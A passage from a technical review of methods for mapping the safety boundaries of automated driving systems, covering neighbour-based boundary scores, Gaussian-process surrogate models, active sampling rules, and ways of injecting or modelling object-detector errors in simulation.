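| 0.03 | about 460 | 9.7% | about 585 |
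| 0.01 | about 4,260 | 10.0% | about 4,610 |

The number of neighbours needed is lowest at an unsafe share below 10%, because the Wilson interval extends further towards 50% than away from it. The true minimum can be slightly higher than the table gives, since the number of unsafe drives must be a whole number. Reducing the score from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 27 times as many simulations.

Sharifi and colleagues allowed about 1,300 simulations per search. Even if all of them fell in the same neighbourhood, the lowest possible score would be about 0.018, so no search method could have produced a score below 0.01.

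A safe case with no simulated neighbours except itself scores 0.77, and an unsafe one scores 1. A search that discovers a new stretch of the boundary therefore scores poorly there until it has run dozens more drives nearby, and it can often improve its score faster by adding drives to an area it has already explored. Sharifi and colleagues intend this penalty, since an estimate from very few drives is uncertain. But their goal includes both precision and completeness, and the score rewards only precision, so another part of the search has to provide for completeness.

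Dense sampling can also make the results look more extensive than they are. If 160 cases all lie within the radius of one another and 9% of them are unsafe, all 160 get a score of about 0.05. They would count as 160 cases near the boundary, even though their scores all rely on the same 160 drives. Sharifi and colleagues limit this by counting only cases that are more than a set distance apart, although such cases can still share many of their neighbours.

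### The radius and the threshold

Both δ and p affect where the boundary appears to be. In the braking example, the true border at 15 m/s is a detection distance of 27.75 metres. Suppose the neighbourhood of a case contains all detection distances up to 2 metres shorter or longer, at the same speed. With p = 0.1, the boundary is at 29.35 metres, where a tenth of this 4-metre range is unsafe. If the radius is 5 metres instead, the boundary moves to 31.75 metres, even though the car is the same. The boundary stays at 27.75 metres for both radii only when p = 0.5.

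A threshold below 0.5 therefore adds a safety margin when the true border is sharp. This may be welcome in a monitor, but an engineer should know the size of the margin, which depends on the radius.

Sharifi and colleagues do not state the radius they used, but it must have been greater than 0.1 if they applied their definitions as written. MLCSHE found, on average, 19.4 cases per search that scored below 0.05 and were more than 0.2 apart. With a radius of 0.1 or less, no simulated drive could have been a neighbour of two of these cases. Each case would then have needed about 160 drives of its own, and 1,300 simulations would have been enough for only eight cases.

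That is a wide neighbourhood. The distance between two cases ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average of two parts. One is the share of categorical settings, such as the weather or an object's label, that differ. The other is the average difference between numerical settings, with each difference divided by that setting's full range. At least 20 of a case's 29 settings are numerical, so moving one coordinate of a box across the entire image changes the distance by at most 0.025, and moving all four changes it by at most 0.1.

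Two cases can therefore be neighbours even if a reported object starts in the top left corner of the image in one case and the bottom right corner in the other. A car might brake hard for one of these objects and ignore the other. The unsafe share around a case is then an average over quite different drives, so a share of 10% is little help in predicting what would happen if the detector's boxes were slightly off.

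The score is also a difference between two shares, so an engineer can't convert it into metres or seconds without knowing how quickly the share changes nearby. For driving and robot navigation agents, *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) instead varies the test along one axis, measures where the agent's behaviour changes, and reports the uncertainty of that location. The result is easier to use, but a case with 29 settings has many possible axes.

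Sharifi and colleagues leave the choice of the threshold p to an expert in the field of application. The threshold is a share of simulated neighbours. A combination that a car meets every day counts the same as one it will never meet, so a threshold of 0.1 does not mean that one real drive in ten may end in a violation.

A cautious expert might still want a much lower threshold, but that makes the score harder to use. An entirely safe neighbourhood with enough simulated cases scores p/(1 − p), which is 0.111 at p = 0.1 but only 0.0101 at p = 0.01. At the lower threshold, a case with 61 safe neighbours and no unsafe ones already scores below 0.05. The cut-off would have to be about 0.01 to exclude every entirely safe neighbourhood, however many drives it contains.

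### Neighbours that the search has chosen

The Wilson interval assumes that the n neighbours are independent random draws from the neighbourhood. Sharifi and colleagues explicitly make this assumption, but their search chooses which cases to simulate and builds new cases by combining parts of earlier ones.

As a result, many neighbours share the same scenario. Suppose 400 neighbours consist of 40 scenarios, each with ten slightly different detector behaviours, and the scenario alone decides the outcome. The 400 drives then provide no more information than 40 would. If a tenth of them are unsafe, the formula gives a score of 0.037, but the evidence supports only 0.145.

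The search can also give a wrong estimate of the unsafe share of the neighbourhood. For the braking car with detection at 29.35 metres and a radius of 2 metres, the unsafe part is the 0.4 metres between 27.35 and 27.75, or 10% of the range. If the search puts 30 of its 100 simulations there, the estimate is 30%. More simulations chosen in the same way would only narrow the interval around that wrong estimate.

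After the search, a tester could check the scores independently by taking a few of the best cases and simulating new neighbours drawn at random. If the true share is 10%, confirming a score of 0.05 takes about 235 drives, or 20 hours on one machine at five minutes each. Sharifi and colleagues report no such check. Their scores are a reasonable way to guide a search, but the intervals behind them are probably too narrow.

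Even with random draws, an unsafe share of 10% would be ambiguous. Every case in the neighbourhood might fail on one run in ten, perhaps because a pedestrian sometimes steps into the road. Or one case in ten might fail on every run while the other nine never do. A finer map of the cases would help only in the second situation, where there is a smaller dangerous region to find and a monitor could learn to recognise it.

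Repeated runs can distinguish a small chance of violation in every case from a few cases that always fail. If a tester runs 40 neighbouring cases ten times each, the first situation produces about one violation per case, and the second produces ten violations in each of four cases and none in the others. The 400 simulations would take about 33 hours. MLCSHE runs each case only once and reuses the result if the case comes up again. This saves simulations for new cases, but it doesn't show whether a violation happened by chance or came from a combination that always fails.

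## Mapping the boundary over driving scenarios with few simulations

Giving a single case a boundary score of 0.05 takes about 160 simulated neighbours. A tester can use far fewer simulations if the outcome changes gradually from one scenario to the next, because each simulation then also gives evidence about many similar scenarios. The tester fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the outcomes of unsimulated scenarios, and runs new simulations mainly where the model's predictions are uncertain.

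Most of this work keeps the vehicle fixed and varies only the conditions, such as speeds, gaps or fog. It therefore maps a performance boundary or, when researchers test the detector alone, a capability boundary.

### Predicting a drive nobody has simulated

The most common surrogate model here is a Gaussian process. It predicts the result of an untried scenario by combining the results so far, giving more weight to those from similar scenarios. It also gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows with the scenario's distance from those already simulated.

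The tester first chooses a kernel k(θ, θ′), a function that measures how similar two scenarios are. If X is the list of simulated scenarios and Y the list of their results, the prediction for a new scenario θ is a normal distribution with

mean μ(θ) = k(θ, X)ᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹Y

variance σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − k(θ, X)ᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹k(θ, X)

Here K contains the similarity of every pair of simulated scenarios, ε allows for noise in the results, and I is the identity matrix. Y does not appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel, the uncertainty depends on which scenarios were simulated and not on the results.

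The braking car makes this concrete. With a detector that always finds stopped vehicles at 30 metres, its limit was 15.7 m/s. A tester who doesn't know this limit simulates two speeds. At 10 m/s the car stops with 15.2 metres to spare, and at 20 m/s it would need another 14.8 metres. The tester uses the kernel 15² × exp(−(v − v′)²/(2 × 5²)), which assumes that margins are typically within about 15 metres of zero and that speeds less than 5 m/s apart have similar margins. With no noise, the predictions are:

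| Speed | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Predicted chance of a safe drive | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10.4 m | 11.9 m | 81% | 23.9 m |
| 12 m/s | 11.4 m | 5.3 m | 98% | 10.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.2 m | 8.9 m | 51% | 2.25 m |

The prediction for 12 m/s is good because a simulated speed is close by. The one for 5 m/s is much too low because the model doesn't include the knowledge that a slower car should stop with more room, and its predictions drift back towards zero away from the data. In *Trade-Offs in Bayesian Active Learning for Feasible Region Identification*, Nikova, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues list poor predictions near the edges of the space among the weaknesses of Gaussian processes.

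This example uses the margin of each drive, but Batsch and colleagues used a variant, Gaussian process classification, which requires only the label, crash or no crash, and returns a probability. In their traffic-jam simulations, the approaching car drove at 40 to 70 km/h, the last vehicle in the jam drove at 5 to 20 km/h, and the radar had an opening angle of 10 to 25 degrees. They fitted the model to two separate sets of 100 simulations, one random and one evenly spread, holding back a tenth of each set for checking. The two estimated boundaries were up to 4.5 units apart, in a distance that mixes km/h and degrees. With 1,000 simulations in each set, the largest gap fell to 1.25.

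A hundred simulations gave a rough boundary for three settings. But Batsch and colleagues chose all the simulations in advance, and many were so far from the boundary that they added little. They planned next to develop a method that concentrates simulations near the boundary.

### Choosing the next simulation

The simplest rule is to simulate the scenario with the greatest uncertainty. Between 5 and 20 m/s, uncertainty is greatest at 5 m/s, where the standard deviation is 11.9 metres. This rule spreads the simulations well, but it does not use the threshold, so it simulates drives that are plainly safe.

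A second approach is to prefer scenarios whose predicted result is close to the threshold γ. The "straddle" rule combines this with uncertainty by choosing the scenario with the highest value of

βσ(θ) − |μ(θ) − γ|

where β sets how much uncertainty counts. With β = 0.5 and a threshold of zero, 15 m/s scores 4.3 and 5 m/s scores −4.5, so the tester simulates 15 m/s. The estimated boundary then moves from 15.0 to 15.5 m/s, close to the true 15.7. If the tester had simulated 5 m/s instead, the estimate would have moved the wrong way, to 13.9 m/s.

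A third rule is to run the simulation expected to most reduce the total uncertainty over all untried scenarios. If p is the predicted probability that a scenario is safe, its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which ranges from zero when p is 0 or 1 to 0.25 when p is one half. Because each simulation also informs predictions about similar scenarios, a scenario in the middle of a poorly known stretch of boundary can be a better choice than a more uncertain one in a corner of the scenario space.

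The rule for choosing simulations can matter more than the choice of surrogate model. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues, 2021) compared Gaussian processes, layered Gaussian processes, ensembles of decision trees, and neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty. The tests used a simple two-dimensional simulator and covered emergency braking, following, lane keeping and parking, with 5 to 20 settings per scenario. On the critical drives, the worst model with targeted simulations often did better than the best model with evenly spread ones.

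In the parking scenario, only about 10 of 10,000 evenly spread simulations ended in a critical crash, so the models had almost no examples to learn from. In all four scenarios, three of the four models could use targeted simulations to flag a group of drives that contained 90% of the critical ones. Critical drives were at least a hundred times as frequent in that group as in the whole space.

The remaining 10% were much harder to find. To catch every critical drive, a tester sometimes had to flag so many others that the model was no better than random selection. Winkelmann and colleagues concede that "a complete identification can not always be achieved". In the lane-keeping test, the controller became unstable in a few specific scenarios, and the neural network treated these rare failures as noise.

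Winkelmann and colleagues also point out that driving tends to violate two assumptions of the usual Gaussian process. The first is that a given change in a setting matters equally everywhere. When another car cuts in, shortening the time gap from 3 seconds to 1 matters far more than shortening it from 10 to 8. The second is that results are equally noisy everywhere, but they may well vary more where the vehicle is close to making a different decision.

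### Safe, unsafe and unresolved regions

*HiddenGems* (Petrov et al., 2022) applied a Gaussian process to simulated manoeuvres tested against requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying in the lane. It alternates between simulating scenarios close to the predicted threshold and scenarios far from any earlier simulation. It works on a grid, which had 33 × 33 = 1,089 cells for two settings.

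A grid becomes unmanageable as the number of settings grows. Five settings at the same resolution give 39 million cells, and HiddenGems has to evaluate its model on all of them before each new simulation. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the grid. Its method, GUARD, searches the continuous space for the highest straddle value.

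GUARD then labels a scenario safe if the predicted chance of passing is at least α, unsafe if the predicted chance of failing is at least α, and unresolved otherwise. With α = 0.7, the braking car scenario would be labeled safe at 5 and 12 m/s and unresolved at 15 m/s. With α = 0.95, the 5 m/s drive would also be unresolved. A higher α makes the safe and unsafe labels more reliable but leaves more of the scenario space unresolved.

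Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten scenarios, including cut-ins, lane changes and merges. Each had five settings, and the planner failed if it came within one metre of another road user. GUARD had 1,000 simulations per scenario. It placed the first 200 by greatest uncertainty and the rest by the straddle rule, and learned during the search how quickly the outcome changes with each setting. Tu and colleagues then compared its labels with a much finer grid of simulations:

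| Method | Space labelled safe or unsafe | Unsafe part found | Share of "safe" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| Grid, four levels per setting | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| HiddenGems, six levels per setting | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |

The last method comes from *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020). It repeatedly splits the space into boxes and marks each one safe, unsafe or unknown at a stated confidence level, based on how large the surrogate model's errors have been.

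GUARD was clearly the best of these methods, but it still labelled 41% of the unsafe part safe or left it unresolved. The comparison was unfavourable to HiddenGems, which was limited to six levels per setting instead of 33. The older methods also did well when there were only one or two settings.

The exact search rule seems to matter less once a search concentrates on the right area. When Tu and colleagues replaced the straddle rule with one that seeks the most severe failures, GUARD's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe scenarios) fell only from 84.2% to 83.4%. They suspect that the unsafe regions were so small that even severe failures were close to the boundary.

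### Tracing the edge of a collision region

If only two settings vary, a tester can map the boundary without a surrogate model. *Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* (2026) borrows an image-processing technique that traces the outline of a shape. The method starts with a few simulations and searches a grid of the two settings for a collision and a safe drive in neighbouring cells, for example by repeatedly halving the distance between a collision and a safe drive. It then follows the edge of the collision region, checking the eight cells around the current one at each step to find where the edge continues.

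In tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system, the method covered 35 two-dimensional spaces from two types of scenario. It simulated less than 11% of the cells and found the same boundary as a simulation of every cell.

Tracing suits two dimensions because the edge is then a line. Following the outline of one collision region doesn't lead to a second, so the search has to find a starting point on each region separately. With three settings, the edge becomes a surface, which has no single direction to follow.

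### Ten rules on the same weather map

In their study of capability boundaries, Li and colleagues compared ten rules for choosing the next test, including contour tracing. They took 7,481 labelled street images from KITTI, a public data set, and edited them to show fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine strengths. There was no vehicle in the loop.

One test, or query, means running a detector on all the images with one combination of weather and computing

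F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of vehicles it found, FP the number of phantoms and FN the number of vehicles it missed. The requirement was an F1 of 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors in the study reached on the unedited images. Three weather factors at nine strengths give 729 combinations.

Their own method, ALONSO, fits a Gaussian process and queries the combination expected to reduce total uncertainty the most. It calculates this expected reduction only for the eight combinations closest to the threshold, relative to their uncertainty, and the eight most uncertain ones.

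A run with fog and low light shows the effect of the rule. After 14 queries, one candidate had an expected reduction of 0.190 at its own setting and 0.185 elsewhere, or about 0.374 in total. Another had a smaller expected reduction at its own setting, 0.146, but 0.259 elsewhere, for a total of 0.405. ALONSO queried the second and measured an F1 of 0.668, just above the requirement. An earlier query at the same light level in slightly thicker fog had given 0.643, so the boundary at that light level lies between the two, at a fog strength of about 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1.

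Li and colleagues measured every combination beforehand, so they could check each rule against the full map. They counted an estimated map as good enough when at most 5% of the failing combinations and at most 5% of the passing ones were on the wrong side of the estimated boundary, and at most 10% of all combinations were still in doubt. A run that had not reached this standard after 128 queries was recorded as taking 128 queries. All ten rules used the same surrogate model.

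| Rule, with three weather factors | Average queries | Runs that reached the standard, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reduction of doubt (ALONSO) | 67.5 | 190 |
| Expected closeness to the threshold | 68.9 | 190 |
| HiddenGems, as its text describes it | 76.2 | 190 |
| Straddle | 88.0 | 174 |
| HiddenGems, as its printed algorithm has it | 92.9 | 160 |
| Grid, refined step by step | 108.3 | 150 |
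| Greatest uncertainty | 113.2 | 120 |
| Farthest from earlier queries | 117.3 | 116 |
| Random | 124.0 | 58 |
| Contour tracing | 127.9 | 1 |

(HiddenGems appears twice because its description and its printed algorithm contradict each other. According to the text, the search shifts towards the threshold as the budget runs out, and according to the algorithm, it shifts away.)

The five rules that use both the threshold and the surrogate model to choose queries did better than the other five. The differences among the top three are modest, so using the threshold matters more than choosing among those three. ALONSO's advantage is larger when counting wrong judgements at weather strengths between the grid points. After a fixed number of queries, it got 23 of 9,120 wrong, compared with 132 for random queries.

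Contour tracing reached the standard in all 50 runs with one factor and in 186 of 190 with two, but in only one run with three. With three factors, the boundary has too many grid points to trace within the limit of 128 queries. In a 9 × 9 grid, a straight boundary has about 9 points on each side, so tracing it takes roughly 18 queries. In a 9 × 9 × 9 grid, a flat boundary has 81 points on each side, so tracing all of it takes about 162. The tracer spent most of its queries completing the corners of one small cube after another. A surrogate model, by contrast, can fill in a smooth surface from a few scattered points.

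Each map applies to only one detector, as the 34.50% error from swapped maps showed. The detectors' general quality does not predict the differences between their maps well. YOLO11s had the highest F1 on the unedited images, at 0.782, followed by Faster R-CNN at 0.734 and RT-DETR-L at 0.699, but only YOLO11s fell below the requirement in the dark with medium fog. Shifting a shared map up or down to fit each detector still left 12.32% of the judgements wrong for the same number of queries, because the detectors differ in which kind of weather affects them most.

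The maps also average over thousands of images, and the result for a single image is much less stable. In three consecutive frames with light fog and dim light, each containing four vehicles, YOLO11s found two, then one, then two. Its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and returned to 0.67. A planner has to act on individual frames, so a car can be in danger in weather that the map marks as acceptable.

Li and colleagues tried to predict the map for a new image using similar images from the same drive. They judged 77.76% of the weather combinations correctly without testing the new image, and 81.95% after four queries on it. They do not establish whether these results hold for real weather on a new route.

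### Knowing when to stop

In practice, a tester has no full map to check against and must decide when to stop in some other way. Nikova and colleagues list four stopping rules: stop when the surrogate model is accurate enough, when the computing time runs out, after a set number of simulations, or when new results barely change the model. Like Tu and colleagues, they chose a set number of simulations, which is easy to plan for but doesn't show how good the map is.

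ALONSO stops when its model has little uncertainty left. After each query, it counts the untested combinations whose 90% interval still includes an F1 of 0.65, and it ends the search once this count is at most 10% of the grid three times in a row. With three factors, which give 729 combinations, the search took 69.28 queries on average. In 188 of the 190 runs, the map met both 5% error limits when the search stopped.

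The other two runs had very small failure regions. Faster R-CNN failed in six combinations in one case and 13 in the other, and when the runs stopped, the map showed one of these as a pass. In the first case, that is a sixth of all failures. A failure region can be so small that it hardly affects the count of doubtful combinations, but safety testing is largely about finding such regions.

The same stopping rule was much less reliable with random queries. It ended the search in 107 runs, but the map met the error limits in only 44 of them. A model with few queries near the boundary can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, so low uncertainty is weak evidence that the map is accurate unless the search has targeted the boundary.

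### Sudden jumps in the outcome

All these surrogate models assume that the outcome changes smoothly, but that assumption fails even in a simple braking test. Nikova and colleagues simulated a car with automatic emergency braking driving past parked vehicles while one of them, hidden at first by another, reverses into the car's lane. They varied only the car's speed, from 5 to 15 m/s, and the reversing speed, from 0 to 5 m/s. Each simulation produced a severity from −1, for a drive in which automatic braking was never needed, to 1, for a collision without any automatic braking.

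When the reversing speed is close to zero, the cars don't collide, but at a slightly higher speed they collide with a severity of more than 0.5. The safe drives also form two separate regions, one of them a thin band along the edge of the space. After 20 initial simulations and 100 chosen ones, none of the eight selection rules tested had produced a reliable map. Yet the best rule mapped the limits of a gearbox design with seven settings in 70 steps. A jump in the outcome can therefore make the boundary harder to map than five extra settings do.

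Part of the difficulty comes from the severity measure, which the researchers calculate differently for drives with and without a collision. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest designing safety measures that change more smoothly, which would help when the measure itself causes the jump in severity, but not when the vehicle really behaves differently on either side of the jump.

Another remedy is to model only the labels. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) reports that methods that predict a numerical result fail on simulations with jumps. It instead uses a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the surface that best separates two groups of points. The method generates candidates along the estimated boundary and simulates a well-spread selection of them, so the search does not keep sampling the same stretch. It generally gave better results,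 especially for strongly curved boundaries and larger numbers of settings. However, a classifier ignores the difference between a narrow pass and a comfortable one.

### Crashes that no car could avoid

A map of where one car crashes does not show which crashes a better car would have avoided. When a bend hides the stopped vehicle until the braking car is 20 metres away, the car, with its half-second delay, hits the vehicle at any speed above 12.8 m/s. A car that braked just as hard but without the delay would stop in time at up to 15.5 m/s. A crash between these speeds is therefore the driving system's failure, while braking can't prevent a crash above 15.5 m/s.

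In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to generate scenarios between the two limits. At each moment of a simulated drive, they compare the gap between two vehicles with the shortest distance in which the vehicles could avoid each other by braking as hard as physically possible, with no reaction time. They also account for how far the car could swerve before impact. The resulting score is negative if neither braking nor steering could prevent a collision. A separate neural network estimates how likely the tested car is to crash.

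A learning algorithm then controls another vehicle and tries to make the tested car crash. Whenever the feasibility score is too low or about to drop too low, the training goal switches from causing a crash to making it possible for the tested car to avoid one.

In CARLA, across eight traffic situations and three learned driving policies, 89.3% of the resulting drives ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best earlier method. ChatScene's drives also contained more moments before the crash at which a collision was already unavoidable. In the red-light scenario, using both of the method's constraints gave a collision rate of 93%, compared with 75% for physical feasibility alone and 37% for the risk estimate alone.

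The collision rates are high partly because these driving policies are simple. They receive only four numbers, one of which indicates whether there is a vehicle in front, and no camera images. Ruan and colleagues generated left-turn scenarios against CARLA's built-in autopilot and replayed them with other systems. The collision rate was 11% for the autopilot and 16% for TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data.

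ScenePilot generates examples and does not map a boundary, but the distinction it draws is also useful for mapping one. A more direct check for a detector is to repeat an unsafe drive with correct bounding boxes in place of its output. If the car still violates the requirement, a better detector would not have helped.

### Adding the detector's outputs

The number of settings is a serious obstacle to applying the same methods to the hazard boundary. Treating the detector's outputs as further settings would remove the need for a new map for every detector, but Sharifi and colleagues describe each case with 29 settings. ALONSO needed about 5.5 queries for one weather factor, 18 for two and 67.5 for three. If every further factor multiplied the number of queries by 3.5, ten factors would need more than 400,000, which would take one machine about four years at five minutes per query.

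That extrapolation may be too pessimistic. Winkelmann and colleagues found that the system's complexity seemed to matter more than the number of settings, and they used 10,000 simulations to model parking with 20 settings. But their simulator ran quickly. With Sharifi and colleagues' set-up, 10,000 simulations would take 35 days, and the search was limited to about 1,300.

Detector outputs also fit the smoothness assumption poorly. Shifting one box by a few pixels can change the whole drive, much like the jump in the emergency-braking test. Other outputs, such as object labels, are categories. A Gaussian process needs a measure of how similar two scenarios are, and it is unclear how similar "pedestrian" is to "lorry" for a planner. GUARD was tested only with continuous settings, and Tu and colleagues identify categories as a gap.

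Finally, a detector outputs a sequence, with new boxes in every frame. At 20 frames per second, a 30-second drive with one visible vehicle produces 600 boxes and 2,400 coordinates. None of the surrogate models described here can use this sequence until someone condenses it into a short list of numbers, and the choice of numbers determines which errors the search can find.

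## Treating the detector's errors as the thing to vary

Developers can leave the detector out of the test and set its outputs themselves, instead of redrawing a map for each new detector. They can then test which outputs the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

Nobody can try them all, so a tester has to narrow the choice. The simplest way is to start with the two extremes.

### A perfect detector and one that is always wrong

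In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) tested a vehicle that used an image classifier, a network that only decides whether a picture contains a vehicle. They simulated the same driving conditions twice, once with a classifier that was always right and once with one that was always wrong.

If the vehicle crashes even with the perfect classifier, a better network would not help. If it stays safe with the always-wrong classifier, Dreossi and colleagues treat the network's errors as harmless. They call what remains the region of uncertainty:

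region of uncertainty = (conditions safe with a perfect classifier) minus (conditions safe with an always-wrong classifier)

They then look for pictures that the real network gets wrong, but only in this region.

Suppose the braking car has a camera and a radar that reliably detects vehicles within 30 metres. If the camera never detects anything, the radar still lets the car stop in time from any speed up to 15.7 m/s. With a perfect camera, the car can stop from 20 m/s, provided the other vehicle is at least 44.8 metres away when it comes into view. The region of uncertainty therefore contains only situations where the car is travelling faster than 15.7 m/s and would have enough room to stop with a perfect camera. The tester can ignore camera errors at lower speeds. Without the radar, a camera that never detects anything would cause a crash at every speed, so the always-wrong simulation would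 rule out nothing. The method therefore saves the most work when the vehicle has a backup for its camera.

The next problem is that there are too many possible pictures to test, since a colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values. Dreossi and colleagues started from a picture of a desert road and varied only the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance, and the brightness. The distance connects the pictures to the simulated drives, because a drive that starts 40 metres from an obstacle needs a picture of an obstacle 40 metres away.

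They ran AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 1,000 such pictures and interpolated between the results to estimate where it fails. It tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss cars in the middle of the road, possibly because its training data included too few pictures of them.

In the main experiment, a simulated car with automatic emergency braking approached a stationary vehicle. The car started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres away. Radar measured the distance within 30 metres, and beyond that the system relied on the classifier for an early warning. These are the drives they report in which AlexNet missed the vehicle:

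| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest gap during the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 m |

A negative gap means the simulated car drove through the vehicle. The same kind of error caused a crash in three drives and did no harm in the other three, even though the speeds and distances were similar.

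Dreossi and colleagues also checked that the error caused the crashes. They repeated the drive at 27 mph from 45 metres with the vehicle at the side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it, and the car kept a gap of 9.1 metres. Another network, Inception-v3, failed on an isolated picture of a car 4.88 metres away, but this error made no difference because the system does not use the classifier at that distance.

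In a second experiment, which did not use the two extreme classifiers, a car in a different simulator had to brake for cows. Its network classified 95% of the validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues found images it misclassified and ran simulations with them, and the car hit the cow in most of those simulations.

These experiments demonstrate the method on a few drives and do not measure how many failures it misses. In the main experiment, each drive combined a starting speed and distance with one picture, so the results don't cover a network whose output changes as the car gets closer.

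### A late detection can be worse than none

The region of uncertainty relies on the assumption that an always-wrong detector is the most dangerous. This is true for the braking car, because an earlier detection never makes it less safe, but it can be false where braking is sometimes the wrong response.

Suppose a 5-metre-long car drives at 15 m/s towards a crossing lane that begins 30 metres ahead and is 3.5 metres wide. Another vehicle will reach the crossing point in 3 seconds. As before, the car begins to brake 0.5 seconds after the first detection and slows at 6 m/s².

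| First detection of the crossing vehicle | Result |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The car stops 3.75 m before the lane |
| After 0.5 seconds | The car's front is 3 m into the lane when the other vehicle arrives |
| Never | The car leaves the lane after 2.6 seconds, before the other vehicle arrives |

The car is safe both with a perfect detector and with one that never detects the other vehicle, so this situation is outside the region of uncertainty. A search restricted to that region would miss the crash that occurs when detection is delayed by half a second.

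Dreossi and colleagues mention that a tester can skip the always-wrong simulation and search everywhere that is safe with a perfect classifier. That search would include the crossing, but it would be larger. It may still be the better choice for a full object detector, because a detector can always be wrong in countless ways, depending on where it puts each box. The danger also depends on the order of these errors.

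### Producing errors at a realistic rate

A tester can also use a perception error model to draw errors at random, about as often as a real detector makes them. At each time step, the model takes a few facts about the scene, such as a vehicle's distance and type, instead of a camera image, and returns the probability that the detector would find the vehicle.

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) built such a model for YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. They ran YOLOv3 on the street photographs in KITTI and recorded which of 37,498 labelled road users it found. They then trained a small neural network to predict each result from 14 numbers describing the object's type, position and rotation, and how much of it was hidden.

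Innes and Ramamoorthy take this approach because a detector may behave quite differently on rendered images than on real photographs. Their error model brings the failure rates from real photographs into the simulator and saves the time needed to render images. But its predictions were only moderately good. Given one object that YOLOv3 had found and one that it had missed, the model gave the found object the higher probability of detection 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

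Random errors create a new problem, because dangerous combinations can be extremely rare. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses an obstacle in 1% of images, in a situation where only a full second of misses leads to a crash. At 20 images per second, the probability is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰ if the misses are independent. (The one-second limit is part of the example and not a measurement.)

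Importance sampling solves this by making errors more frequent in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. Each simulated crash gets the weight

w = product over all frames of (probability of the output under the error model) / (probability used in the simulation)

and the estimated crash probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulations. In the example, a tester could raise the miss rate to 90% during the critical second. About 12% of the drives would then crash, each with a weight of (0.01/0.9)²⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Multiplying the two gives the correct 10⁻⁴⁰.

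Choosing when to raise the miss rate is difficult. If the tester sets it to 50% for a whole drive of 100 frames, the 80 frames outside the critical second typically contain about 40 misses. These misses are irrelevant to the crash, but they multiply the crash's weight by about 10⁻⁵⁶. The estimate then depends mostly on a few unusual drives with hardly any irrelevant misses, and a normal number of simulations is unlikely to include one.

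Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore let an algorithm learn the miss rate as a function of the distance between the cars. It runs in ten stages of 100 simulations each. After each stage, it selects the drives that came closest to a crash and adjusts the miss rates to make similar drives more likely. It gives more weight to drives that are more probable under the error model, but limits the differences in weight so that a few drives do not determine the new rates. Another 100 simulations then provide the estimate.

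They tested this in CARLA with one car following another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. The front car brakes suddenly, and the following car makes an emergency stop if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. They counted a gap below 2 metres as a crash.

| How the errors were drawn | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| At the error model's own rate | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection rate of 50% at every distance | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
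| Learned detection rate | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At distances where a miss does no harm, the learned detection rates stayed close to the error model's, at 98% to 99.9% of frames. They fell gradually as the car approached the distance at which it had to brake. Nobody can check the final estimate directly, because it would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ ordinary simulations to see a single crash. Three measures of how close a drive came to a crash gave similar estimates, between 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

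The estimate is probably far too low for a real car, because the method treats the error in each frame as independent once the 14 numbers are known. Real misses tend to last, and in the recordings that Kaul and colleagues analysed, one system missed the car ahead for 16 seconds. Suppose a detector misses an object in 1% of frames overall, but after each miss has a 95% chance of missing it again in the next frame. The probability of 20 consecutive misses starting at a given frame is then 0.01 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.4%, instead of the 10⁻⁴⁰ that independent errors would give. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their 14 numbers leave out weather, time of day and reflections from the road, all of which can make a detector fail for many frames in a row. Their model also produces no phantom objects.

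The hazard boundary shows how late a detector can find a vehicle without creating a hazard, and so what any detector has to achieve. Even a perfect error model would not locate this boundary, because it gives only the probability that a particular detector finds a vehicle too late. An engineer needs that probability to judge whether a car is safe enough to sell.

### Injecting six types of error

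A tester who has no error model can inject a fixed set of errors and compare the results. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) does this at an intersection without traffic lights. A simulated car has to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles have the right of way. Its controller predicts when the street will be clear and adjusts the car's speed to arrive then.

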